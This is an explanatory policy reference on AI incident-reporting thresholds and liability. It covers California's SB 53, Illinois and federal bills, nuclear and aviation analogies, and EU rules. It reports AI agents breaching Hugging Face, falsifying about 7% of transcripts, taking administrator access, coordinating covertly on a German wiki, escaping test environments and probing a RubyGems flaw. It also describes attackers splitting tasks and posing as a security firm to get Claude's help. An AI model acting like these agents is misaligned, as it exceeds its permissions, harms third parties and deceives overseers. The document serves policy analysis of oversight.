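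Critics think the terms were too narrow. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Fortune that they made a truly independent investigation impossible. He compared it to a plane crash inquiry in which someone has already destroyed the wreckage and the investigators have days to read thousands of pages of logs. David Krueger of the University of Montreal said that groups like METR depend on the companies for access and want to stay on good terms with them. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It acknowledges that the worry that companies might stop inviting investigators in affected its judgement calls in drafting, but it stands by its conclusions and considers the exercise an excellent precedent.

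The agreement's terms were sufficient for naming the models, which was one of the seven questions. They did not cover when OpenAI could or should have known, which matters more for a legal deadline that runs from discovery. METR had earlier argued that an investigation should also establish whether an incident was part of a broader pattern, but the agreement did not cover that either.

The investigators also had trouble with the records. Agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, although METR found only small and obvious tests of the technique. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI erased earlier messages in the repository when it tried to fix it on 6 July. Agents had administrator access to the system that held the main message board by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the board. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the messages but cannot rule it out.

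The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do much of the analysis. METR did not catch the model lying but is not confident that it would have noticed if the model had. The same problem will recur whenever an incident produces more text than people can read.

### Models that leave no central log

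The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The developer cannot see their requests or ban them. Wiener told Mission Local that countless such models are already available, many from overseas.

If the attacker rents access to an open-weight model from a hosting company, that company may have logs. If he runs the model on his own machine, the only complete record is there, and the police have to seize the machine before he wipes it. A copy of the weights would be good evidence, since investigators can check whether it exactly matches the published file. If he has fine-tuned the model, the files will differ, but specialists may still be able to show that his version came from the published one.

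An attacker's software sometimes reveals which model it used. In August 2025 the security company ESET reported finding ransomware whose code named the small open-weight OpenAI model it relied on. The code did not show who had written it, and researchers at New York University then explained that it was their experimental prototype. The model was almost certainly too small to be a frontier model, so its developer would have had nothing to report under the state laws even if criminals had used it to cause a disaster.

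The reporting duty applies to the developer of an open-weight frontier model, but that developer would normally learn about an attack from the police or the news and might have no way to confirm that its model was used.

### Attacks that use several models

The GTG-1002 attackers split their work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic could piece the tasks together because they all passed through its own systems. It acknowledges that it can see only the use of Claude, so if the group had sent half the tasks to another company's model, Anthropic would not have seen them.

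Suppose a group uses one company's model to study a power grid, a second company's model to write software and an open-weight model to run the attack. The first company has a log of questions about electricity, and the second has a log of ordinary programming. Neither log looks like evidence of a catastrophe, and SB 53 does not require the companies to share this information with each other. The police might eventually work out how the group used the models by examining its computers. Even then, each developer would have to decide whether its own model's role was a material contribution.

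When several models are involved in an incident, it is much easier to work out what each one did if a single company runs them all, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face attack. Most of the difficulty comes from evidence being split between companies, and the number of models matters less.

### When a developer "discovers" an incident

California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. The Medicare breach was not reportable under SB 53, as far as anyone knows, but its dates show how the rule might work. If somebody had been injured and OpenAI had known by 12 August, its report would have been due by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed Services Australia. OpenAI might have argued that it discovered the incident only when it finished investigating. In New York or Illinois, where a reasonable belief is enough to start the reporting period, the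 period would have ended on 15 August.

The rule does not address the eight weeks before 12 August. A developer that does not search its old logs discovers nothing, and SB 53 does not expressly require it to search them. Because a developer must follow its own framework, the Attorney General has some basis for acting against one that promised thorough monitoring and then neglected it, but very little for acting against one that promised only "appropriate" monitoring.

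A harm threshold makes discovery even harder because different organisations usually hold the evidence of harm and the evidence of the model's role. A hospital may know that its computers failed and a patient died. The developer may know that an agent entered a server it should not have touched, but not that the server belonged to a hospital. Neither has discovered the reportable incident until they talk to each other. The Medicare case suggests that this can be slow even when nobody disputes the facts. Almost a month passed before OpenAI contacted the agency, and the agency needed five more days to confirm the flaw.

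Voluntary disclosure may not fill the gap. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting its models' misbehaviour, along with six incidents. These did not include the Medicare breach, which it had known about for a month. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that cases affecting a third party go on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. Giving a victim time to repair its systems is a fair reason to delay publication, but not to delay telling the victim.

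### What reports from the public can add

Members of the public can report incidents to Cal OES, and events in September 2026 show that they might find many. After the report on the German website, volunteers searched for other affected sites, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes a growing list. The volunteers matched strings of text and usernames from the German site with those on other sites, or noticed agents asking the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. All the investigators who spoke to Reuters counted more than ten affected sites, although their totals differed and Reuters could not verify every claim.

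Volunteers can search only what is publicly visible. They found message boards on open websites but could not have found the Medicare breach, whose traces were on a government server. They also have to guess how incidents are related. Researchers told Fortune (2026) that the newly found sites were probably the work of a different group of agents from the Hugging Face attackers, because the agents behind the sites had permission to use the web. This inference is sensible, but OpenAI could check it in its logs.

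Automated collection of public reports adds further errors. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that compiles AI incidents from the news. An AI-generated entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), dates the start of the German incident to May 2023. A second entry for the same incident, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), gives spring 2024. An official who relied on the monitor might count two incidents and blame models that were two or three years too old.

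Even an accurate report can sit unread. Services Australia checked its public inbox only once a day, and the minister responsible admitted that it attracted hoaxes. OpenAI's email sat there for almost 36 hours, although it came from the company that had caused the breach. Cal OES will also have to sort genuine reports from hoaxes, and the law does not require it to review reports from the public.

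A public report is most valuable when it comes from a victim, who has the evidence that the developer lacks. If Cal OES passed the report on to the developer, the developer could no longer easily claim that it had discovered nothing, and in New York or Illinois the same information might give it a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. An early report would also give the Attorney General a chance to subpoena the developer's logs before the developer deletes them.

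## Harm thresholds as triggers and limits of liability

SB 53 imposes no further consequences for the harm once a developer has reported a catastrophe. Injured and bereaved people must rely on ordinary law, mainly negligence and product liability, which the act leaves intact.

SB 53 may still help victims indirectly. According to AGORA's copy of the act, the legislature found that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. A finding creates no duty, but a victim's lawyer could quote it to a jury and compare the company's conduct with its published framework. California courts also presume negligence when someone breaks a safety statute and causes the kind of injury it was designed to prevent. A developer that had ignored its framework would answer that SB 53 is a disclosure law and was not meant to set a standard of care.

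Victims have no right to sue under SB 53 itself, which gives that right only to employees whom a developer has punished for speaking up. Similarly, McDermott notes that the Illinois bill has no private right of action.

### What SB 1047 would have added

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a breach caused a death, an injury or damage to property, the Attorney General could have sued for damages, including punitive damages, and for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. Because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, the maximum penalty would have been at least $10 million, ten times the maximum in SB 53.

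SB 1047 would have required developers to guard against mass casualties, but the state could have sued after a single death. The bill would also have required courts to disregard a corporate structure that a company had set up to avoid liability.

SB 53 includes none of this. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that safety and liability provisions were traded away after lobbying by the technology industry.

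### A threshold that protects the developer

Illinois's SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, proposed the reverse of SB 1047. A developer would not have been liable for critical harm unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), the text of the bill, defines critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage to rights in property. These figures, which triggered duties for developers in New York's first RAISE Act, would have triggered this immunity in Illinois.

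Suppose a developer carelessly releases a model that contributes to 99 deaths, and a court values each death at $10 million. The developer owes $990 million, but it would owe nothing if one more person died.

The bill would also have given developers a reason to argue for a high total of harm, whereas a developer deciding whether to report under SB 53 benefits from a low one. A developer claiming the Illinois shield would have wanted injuries such as broken wrists to count as serious, while the victims' families would have had to argue that the harm was smaller. The definition also had no "single incident" limit, so a developer might have added up unrelated frauds until they passed $1 billion and then claimed immunity for all of them.

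To qualify for the shield, a developer had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. It had to follow the protocol only "prior to the release" of the model, so it would have kept its protection even if it neglected the protocol afterwards. It could also qualify by committing to the EU's safety requirements or by agreeing to let a federal agency test its models, if it already had a similar protocol.

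Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. An OpenAI spokesperson said the approach reduces the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

The best argument for the bill is that a company facing unlimited claims might release less or move elsewhere, and that immunity is a strong incentive to publish a protocol. But immunity was a far larger reward than the effort of publishing one justified. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that fault usually doesn't matter when a company engages in highly dangerous activities, so a test of intent or recklessness sets the bar very low. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, called the approach "pretty indefensible".

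The bill never reached a vote of the full Senate. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the Senate extended the committee deadline three times and returned the bill to its Assignments Committee on 22 May. It had gone no further by mid-June, and it will lapse if nobody revives it before the legislature's term ends in January 2027. The legislature passed SB 315, which is now law, in May. OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed SB 315, according to *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026).

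### The duty of care in Congress

A federal law could settle the matter for every state. On 11 September 2026, Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* described a proposed "duty of care" that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. John Thune, then the Senate majority leader, was negotiating it with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar.

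In ordinary law, a person injured by a breach of a duty of care can sue. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described a Senate version of this duty that relied on the commerce secretary, who could ask for proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products. The duty would apply before anyone was hurt, so it would not depend on the number of victims. But Reuters could not establish what "reasonable" would mean, and it did not list a victim's right to sue among the powers it described.

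The proposal would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. If this bar covered only statutes like SB 53, victims would lose little, because those statutes give them no right to sue. If it also covered ordinary negligence suits, the federal duty could leave victims worse off than they are now.

By October the three senators had drafted a bill on catastrophic risk, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Congress has not passed it, and President Trump had suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI. Democrats then won control of Congress in the November elections. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* quotes Cruz as hoping for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress. As of 4 December, lawmakers had not agreed on the core ideas or on whether to override state law, according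 to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

Several other bills would let victims sue without waiting for a catastrophe:

- The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability to AI systems. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* explains that private parties, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could all sue over defective design or a failure to warn.
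- Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would create claims against those who develop or operate agents that hack, as would the CLAIM Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).
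- The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would impose a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm of any size. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) compares it to product liability.

Either of the bills on hacking would give a company in Hugging Face's position a federal claim, even though nobody died and its losses were far below $1 billion.

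Other proposals keep a catastrophic threshold but give it stronger consequences. Anthropic's draft federal bill would let a judge in Washington block a model, at the Commerce Department's request, if it posed an imminent risk of harm above SB 53's casualty or property figures. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that no incident the leading labs have disclosed has caused harm on that scale. This wouldn't by itself prevent a judge from acting, because the draft's test is the risk of future harm. According to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill.

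Two proposals would respond to harm that has already happened. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown when AI systems cause certain catastrophic incidents. A bill that Representative Ro Khanna plans to introduce would make it a crime to deploy a model that destroys a civilian population. Crowell & Moring lists both among the plans for the next Congress.

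### Why paying afterwards may not be enough

Liability deters carelessness because a company expects to pay for the harm it causes. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that this deterrent weakens when the harm could exceed everything the company owns.

Suppose a developer is worth $20 billion, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its model causes a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The average cost to society is $1 billion a year. The developer can lose no more than $20 billion, so its own average cost is $20 million a year. A precaution that halves the risk for $100 million a year would save society $500 million a year but the developer only $10 million. If the developer considers only money, it won't pay for the precaution.

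A negligence rule reduces this problem a little, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing. If the same precaution cost $15 million, a developer that was liable regardless of fault would still refuse it, because it would save the developer only $10 million. Under a negligence rule, the developer would take the precaution, because doing so would free it from the whole $20 million. If the precaution cost $100 million, the developer would refuse it under either rule.

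The state thresholds are well below the losses that the largest companies could pay. The Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 killed 11 people and has cost BP more than $60 billion, but BP survived. Google could pay for an event just over the $1 billion threshold. A developer with revenue of $600 million might not be able to, and no developer could pay for a severe pandemic.

Some harms also leave nobody able to sue, or no developer who can be identified and made to pay. If an AI system killed or permanently disempowered most of humanity, no court would hear the claim. In less extreme cases, the attacker may have used an open-weight model that investigators cannot identify, or the developer may have gone out of business before the victims fell ill. Even victims who can identify a solvent developer must prove that its model caused their harm.

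Courts also exclude much of the damage from liability. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that businesses near a large gas leak could not recover lost income from the gas company if they had suffered no injury or property damage. Most of the economic cost of a pandemic would be lost income of this kind.

### Charging for catastrophe in smaller cases

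In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argues that courts should award punitive damages when an AI system causes a harm that its developer can pay for, if the same conduct risked one too large for it to pay for. The punitive damages would reflect the catastrophe that might have happened, so the developer would pay for the risk while it still had the money.

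For example, suppose an agent ignores its instructions and does $1 million of damage to a company's network. The court concludes that releasing the agent carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $100 billion more than the developer could pay. The expected cost of that risk is $10 million. If the court expects five lawsuits of this size, it could add $2 million to each award, so that the developer would pay the full $10 million over the five cases.

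Weil's rule would be most useful in cases like the breach of Hugging Face, where the damage was small enough for OpenAI to pay for and the victim had good records.

The court would have to put a number on the probability of a catastrophe, which developers seldom do. Two juries' estimates could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. A supporter could reply that ordinary damages treat the risk as zero, which is certainly wrong, but a company would still find it hard to plan around awards that depended on a jury's guess.

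The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few awards above nine times the compensation would be valid. The $2 million awards in the example are twice the compensation, but if the chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 1,000, each award would have to be $20 million, or 20 times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court barred juries from punishing a company for injuries to people outside the lawsuit, and most of a catastrophe's victims would not be part of the lawsuit. Weil's side can cite *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), where the court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused much greater harm.

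California's rules on punitive damages are even stricter, requiring clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Weil would drop any such requirement because a developer can create an enormous risk without malice. Doing so in California would almost certainly require legislation.

Companies might also respond by preventing the small harms without reducing the large risk. A developer could use a simple filter to stop its agents from damaging customers' networks, even though the filter would be useless against a more capable model. Some catastrophes may also arrive without smaller harms first. If a model behaved well until it could do enormous damage, there would be no earlier lawsuits in which to charge for the risk. The proposal therefore works best for dangers that first show up in minor accidents, as cyberattacks by agents have done.

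### The accident that was not extraordinary

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident, but also requires reactor operators to buy insurance and contribute to a common pool. Together these now provide about $16 billion for victims. SB 3444 would have limited liability without creating any fund.

In 1966 Congress added a harm threshold to the Price-Anderson Act. If the regulator finds that an accident was an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the companies can no longer argue that they were not at fault or that the victim was careless. A victim can also sue within three years of discovering the injury, even if state law sets a shorter limit. Victims must still prove that the radiation harmed them.

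The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes the finding under two tests, and an accident must meet both. The first concerns radiation outside the plant, such as a possible dose of 20 rem to someone's whole body. The second concerns damage, and the accident can meet it in any of these ways:

- Within 30 days, radiation kills five people outside the plant or puts them in hospital.
- One person outside the plant suffers $2.5 million of damage, or everyone together suffers $5 million.
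- At least 50 people each suffer $5,000 of damage, and the total is at least $1 million.

These amounts are a small fraction of SB 53's $1 billion. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and more than 100,000 people left the area. Yet about a year later, the commission decided that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. The highest dose anyone outside the plant could have received was about 0.1 rem, one two-hundredth of the whole-body threshold.

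The decision was sound under the threshold's tests, but those tests measured radiation, and most of the harm came from fear, evacuation and lost business. The threshold's designers had pictured a different accident. The Hugging Face breach exposed a similar mismatch in California's threshold.

The public still received money despite the decision. Insurers had begun paying evacuees' expenses within days, and their payments for claims and litigation eventually came to about $71 million. A finding would also have done little for the roughly 2,000 people who later sued over cancer and other illnesses. In 1996 a federal judge ruled against them because they could not show that they had received enough radiation to cause their illnesses, and plaintiffs must prove causation even when there is a finding.

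### Attacks that nobody certified

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires them to offer the cover and, in return, commits the federal government to paying a share of very large losses. The Treasury Secretary must first certify the event as an act of terrorism, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, and cannot certify an event that caused $5 million or less in insured property and casualty losses. Even after certification, the government pays only if the industry's losses exceed $200 million.

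No Treasury secretary appears ever to have certified an attack. The closest case was the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013, which killed three people and injured more than 260. President Obama called it an act of terror. The insured property and casualty losses seem to have stayed below $5 million, since health insurers paid most of the medical bills and those payments don't count toward the total. The Treasury neither certified the bombing nor announced a decision not to.

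After the Boston Marathon bombing, the Treasury's decision on whether to certify the attack under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act mattered to some businesses near the finish line, although none of them could have received federal money. Insurers had written the word "certified" into their own policies, so a shop's coverage for a broken window could depend on a decision that the Treasury had no deadline to make. A legislature that creates an official label cannot control who else will use it. If an AI law produced formal findings of catastrophe, insurers would probably write those into their policies as well.

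### Who makes the finding

| | SB 53 | Extraordinary nuclear occurrence | Certified act of terrorism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides first | The developer | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Treasury Secretary |
| Can a court review the decision? | Yes, if the Attorney General sues | No | No |
| What it changes | The developer must report | Companies lose some defences | Federal money can flow |
| Known cases | None announced | Apparently none | Apparently none |

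Both federal thresholds have gone unused for decades, but this does not prove that officials are too timid. The United States has had no nuclear accident on the scale of Chernobyl since 1966 and no second attack on the scale of 11 September, and the commission and the Treasury might act quickly if it did. When events were serious but fell short of the disaster the drafters had imagined, officials either took a year to decide that the threshold had not been met or issued no decision.

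An official finding gives victims, insurers and companies the same answer, and it means the company with the most to lose doesn't make the first decision. California has no procedure for making such a finding, though Cal OES gave legislators a non-binding view of the Hugging Face attack.

The nuclear model would be difficult to copy for AI, however. The commission could compare a measured dose with a published number, so outsiders could check its reasoning. An official applying SB 53's definition would have to judge contribution, foreseeability and human oversight, each of which lawyers could dispute for years. Putting such judgements beyond the reach of the courts, as Congress did with radiation doses, would be unwise.

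The official may also have reasons not to declare that a catastrophe has occurred. A regulator that does so invites questions about its own supervision, and a state that hosts the leading AI companies may not want to hold one of them responsible. An elected attorney general might instead have an incentive to declare a catastrophe. A legislature could limit both incentives by setting a deadline, requiring written reasons, and letting victims ask a court for the finding if the official misses the deadline.

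The choice matters most if the finding controls whether victims can recover anything. Under Price-Anderson, victims can still bring ordinary lawsuits without a finding, though a finding makes their claims easier to win. The main class action over Three Mile Island settled for $25 million in 1981, less than a year after the commission decided that the accident was not extraordinary.

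## Where else the reporting line could be drawn

Compensation has to wait until someone has been harmed, but reporting can start earlier. In three of their four reporting categories, California, New York and Illinois require developers to report only after harm has occurred. The breach of Hugging Face has prompted several proposals to change that. The EU already sets a lower threshold for reporting, and American aviation has collected reports of near misses for half a century.

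### What waiting for harm costs

Arnold and Llerena object that reports of mass harm add little to what the public already knows. The model's role would still be new information, and it would be urgent if the same model was answering other people's questions about the weapon used. A bigger problem is that such reports would be extremely rare. If the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, a duty triggered only by a catastrophe would produce about one report every thousand years.

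Smaller events happen often enough for regulators to learn from them. Suppose a regulator thinks a developer's agents escape their test environment either about 5 or about 20 times a year, and gives the higher rate a 10% chance. If the regulator then counts 15 escapes in a year, the probability of the higher rate rises to about 97%, assuming the escapes are independent. In the earlier example, three years without a catastrophe lowered the regulator's estimate only from 10% to 9.5%.

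A defender of the harm threshold can answer that this regulator has learned only about escapes, not catastrophes. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. The refinery's rate of personal injuries had been improving, and an independent panel later concluded that BP had mistaken this for evidence that its processes were safe. Falls and cuts have different causes from explosions. The number of agents that post on somebody's website without permission may be an equally poor guide to the risk of a biological attack.

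This justifies choosing near misses carefully, but it is a weak reason to ignore them. An agent that breaks into a company's servers without human direction has already done what the unsupervised-crime limb describes, except for the scale of the damage. Biological weapons offer fewer such events because their early signs are mostly conversations that may be innocent, like the five cases Anthropic described in September 2026.

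Arnold and Llerena's other main objection is that the definition requires developers to have information beforehand that the report itself should produce. Every trigger requires some facts, but a developer learns some much sooner than others. On the first day, it can see that an agent connected to a server outside the sandbox or that part of a log is missing. It may need weeks to decide whether the agent deceived anyone, and it may never settle whether the risk of catastrophe was materially higher than people thought. A law can use the early facts as its trigger and ask for the rest later. Arnold and Llerena suggest something similar for cases where a full report would interfere with containing the incident: the company would send a simple notice, then a thorough account once the event was over or when officials asked for it.

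An early report also helps only if somebody can act on it. Cal OES cannot order a developer to do anything about an incident, and Arnold and Llerena concede that reports that stay inside a state agency with little authority bring most of the burden and little of the benefit. Its officials could still warn likely victims. OpenAI noticed irregular activity by its agents as early as May 2026, and a warning to popular software sites that month might have made the July attack harder.

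California's legislature may have had a narrower purpose in mind. One finding in AGORA's copy of SB 53 describes incident reporting as a way to monitor the "post-deployment impacts" of AI, which would not include an attack by an unreleased model during a test.

### What a lower bar costs

The most common argument for a high bar is that a low one would bring a small agency more reports than it could handle. This has happened in American finance, where institutions must report transactions they suspect involve crime, and regulators can fine them heavily for missing one. They filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The economist Előd Takáts showed in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) how large fines for failing to report can lead banks to report so much that the reports no longer help investigators identify the transactions that matter.

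Frontier AI has far fewer companies than banking and, so far, far fewer events. OpenAI counted a little over 80 losses of control, and one official could read 80 short reports in a few days. The volume will grow as companies run more agents, and a penalty of up to $1 million for an unreported incident would encourage the same defensive reporting as in banking. A state could avoid much of this by asking companies to report minor events in a periodic summary. Large frontier developers already send a summary every three months on the risks of models they use internally.

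Officials also need enough money to understand the reports they receive. The US government's main AI testing centre has a budget of about $15 million a year, while Britain's AI Security Institute has almost $90 million, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. Neither body handles California's reports, but the comparison suggests that a government's capacity to assess AI incidents depends heavily on how much it chooses to spend.

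Companies also object to the burden. A California Assembly analysis of a different bill, on AI systems that control critical infrastructure, notes that the industry's main objection seemed to disappear once the incident reporting system was removed. Writing a report costs little, so companies probably worry more about the cost of finding incidents and about what happens after they file. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that stronger security for testing and training its models caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and quotes a business executive who argues that smaller competitors may struggle to absorb such costs. But a company that runs agents capable of hacking needs to monitor them whether or not it must report what it finds.

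A low bar could also discourage companies from looking for problems, and this objection is harder to answer. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents, according to *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* on the German technology site Hardwareluxx. No state reporting rule required the search. If every discovery created a legal record, the next company might search less thoroughly. The Attorney General's lawsuit against OpenAI already relies on a figure of 80 incidents that the company itself supplied.

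However, the harm threshold gives companies the same bad incentive, since a developer that never looks has nothing to report. The remedy under either system is to require developers to look. Arnold and Llerena point out that if only a risk assessment triggers the duty to report, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, companies will be tempted to do fewer or worse ones. They would also let companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that no company is punished for having looked.

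The last argument for waiting is that harm is easy to recognise, while near misses are open to dispute. A death is easy to recognise, but lawyers could argue for years over what counts as a "serious injury" or a "single incident", or whether property damage reached $1 billion. Near misses can also be defined clearly, as the rules for aircraft show.

### How American aviation reports near misses

An aircraft operator in the United States must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately after an accident. It must also do so after certain listed events even if nobody was hurt, including an in-flight fire, a mid-air collision, a flight control failure, and a required crew member becoming too ill to work. The list also includes damage to other people's property above $25,000, compared with the $1 billion figure in SB 53.

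Aviation rules list the events that must be reported, so nobody has to estimate how close the aircraft came to crashing. An AI law could use a similar list, which might include an agent reaching a network it had no permission to enter, using stolen credentials, altering its own logs, or copying model weights out of the company. The breach of Hugging Face would have met at least the first three of these descriptions. The weakness of a list is that it covers only what its drafters thought of, and AI developers have much less experience of their failures than airlines have of theirs.

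Aviation deals with this weakness through a separate, voluntary system. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 so that pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licences.

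Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file a report. They describe what happened in their own words and add details such as the aircraft type, altitude and weather. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone the author with questions. They send back the part of the form that names the author and keep no copy. If a report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. Many of the anonymised reports go into a public database.

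Pilots also have a selfish reason to file. The FAA is not allowed to use the reports to punish them. If it learns of a violation another way, it will waive the penalty for a pilot who filed within ten days, as long as the violation was inadvertent and the pilot has committed no others in the previous five years. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, but it does not verify them and cannot order anyone to act on them. It also warns against using them to measure how often incidents happen, because a rise in reports of near collisions could mean more near collisions or more pilots willing to admit to them. Once the reporter's name is removed, nobody can ask them follow-up questions.

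The expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 pointed to aviation and pharmaceuticals as models for recording AI incidents, according to FBM's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and identifies seven design choices. The amount of risk that must materialise is one of them, separate from whether reporting is compulsory and whether the reporter stays anonymous. A state could therefore keep a high threshold for compulsory reports and add a confidential channel for everything below it.

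However, anonymity would be harder to provide in AI. Thousands of crews fly similar routes in similar aircraft, so an unnamed report could have come from any of them. Only a few companies train frontier models, and anyone reading about 700 agents attacking a model-sharing platform would guess which company was involved. A confidential channel would also have imposed no duty on OpenAI. The state would have learned of the irregular activity in May only if someone, such as an engineer who noticed it, chose to report it.

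### The EU's "serious incident"

The EU AI Act sets its bar much lower than the American state laws. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
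- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under the EU definition, one death is enough, and no weapon, cyberattack or escape from control is required. The word "indirectly" also covers harm that occurs through a person's decision. If a model misreads a scan and a doctor who relies on it gives the wrong treatment, the injury can count. The 200 deaths from wrong medical advice, one of the invented cases earlier in this reference, would be reportable in the EU but not in California.

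Article 55 applies this definition to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose such risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Providers of these models must keep track of serious incidents and report relevant information, including possible corrective measures, to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The act sets no deadline in days, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, does so for the companies that sign it, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta.

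| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights duties | 15 days |

Companies have more time to report a death than a damaged power grid, probably because a failing grid or a continuing cyberattack may still be doing harm that quick action could limit. The period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model led to the harm is enough. The company must then provide updates on an unresolved case at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must keep its records of the incident for at least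 five years.

The Code does not require a company to report a near miss on its own. A company may have to reassess its safety framework after a near miss, if the near miss suggests that a model's risks are no longer acceptable. When a company reports a serious incident, it should also include any related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on earlier near misses. The AI Office may therefore learn about a company's near misses only after one of the company's models has been involved in a serious incident.

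The five-day rule has a legal difficulty because the act's own list does not include cybersecurity breaches, and the Code, which is voluntary, cannot expand the statute. A company could therefore argue that a break-in counts only if it also caused serious harm to property, for example, or violated people's fundamental rights.

### How the EU rules have worked in 2026

The Hugging Face breach was the first prominent test. Officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before announcing them (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable under the act but that future incidents may not be.

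OpenAI seems to read the duty narrowly. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the company had filed no formal report on two other incidents by 18 September. In one, its agents used the German programmers' website as a message board. In the other, according to independent researchers, its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. Other reporting says the Commission confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI, which may have been the one on Hugging Face. Euractiv notes that the act leaves it unclear how serious an incident must be to require a report.

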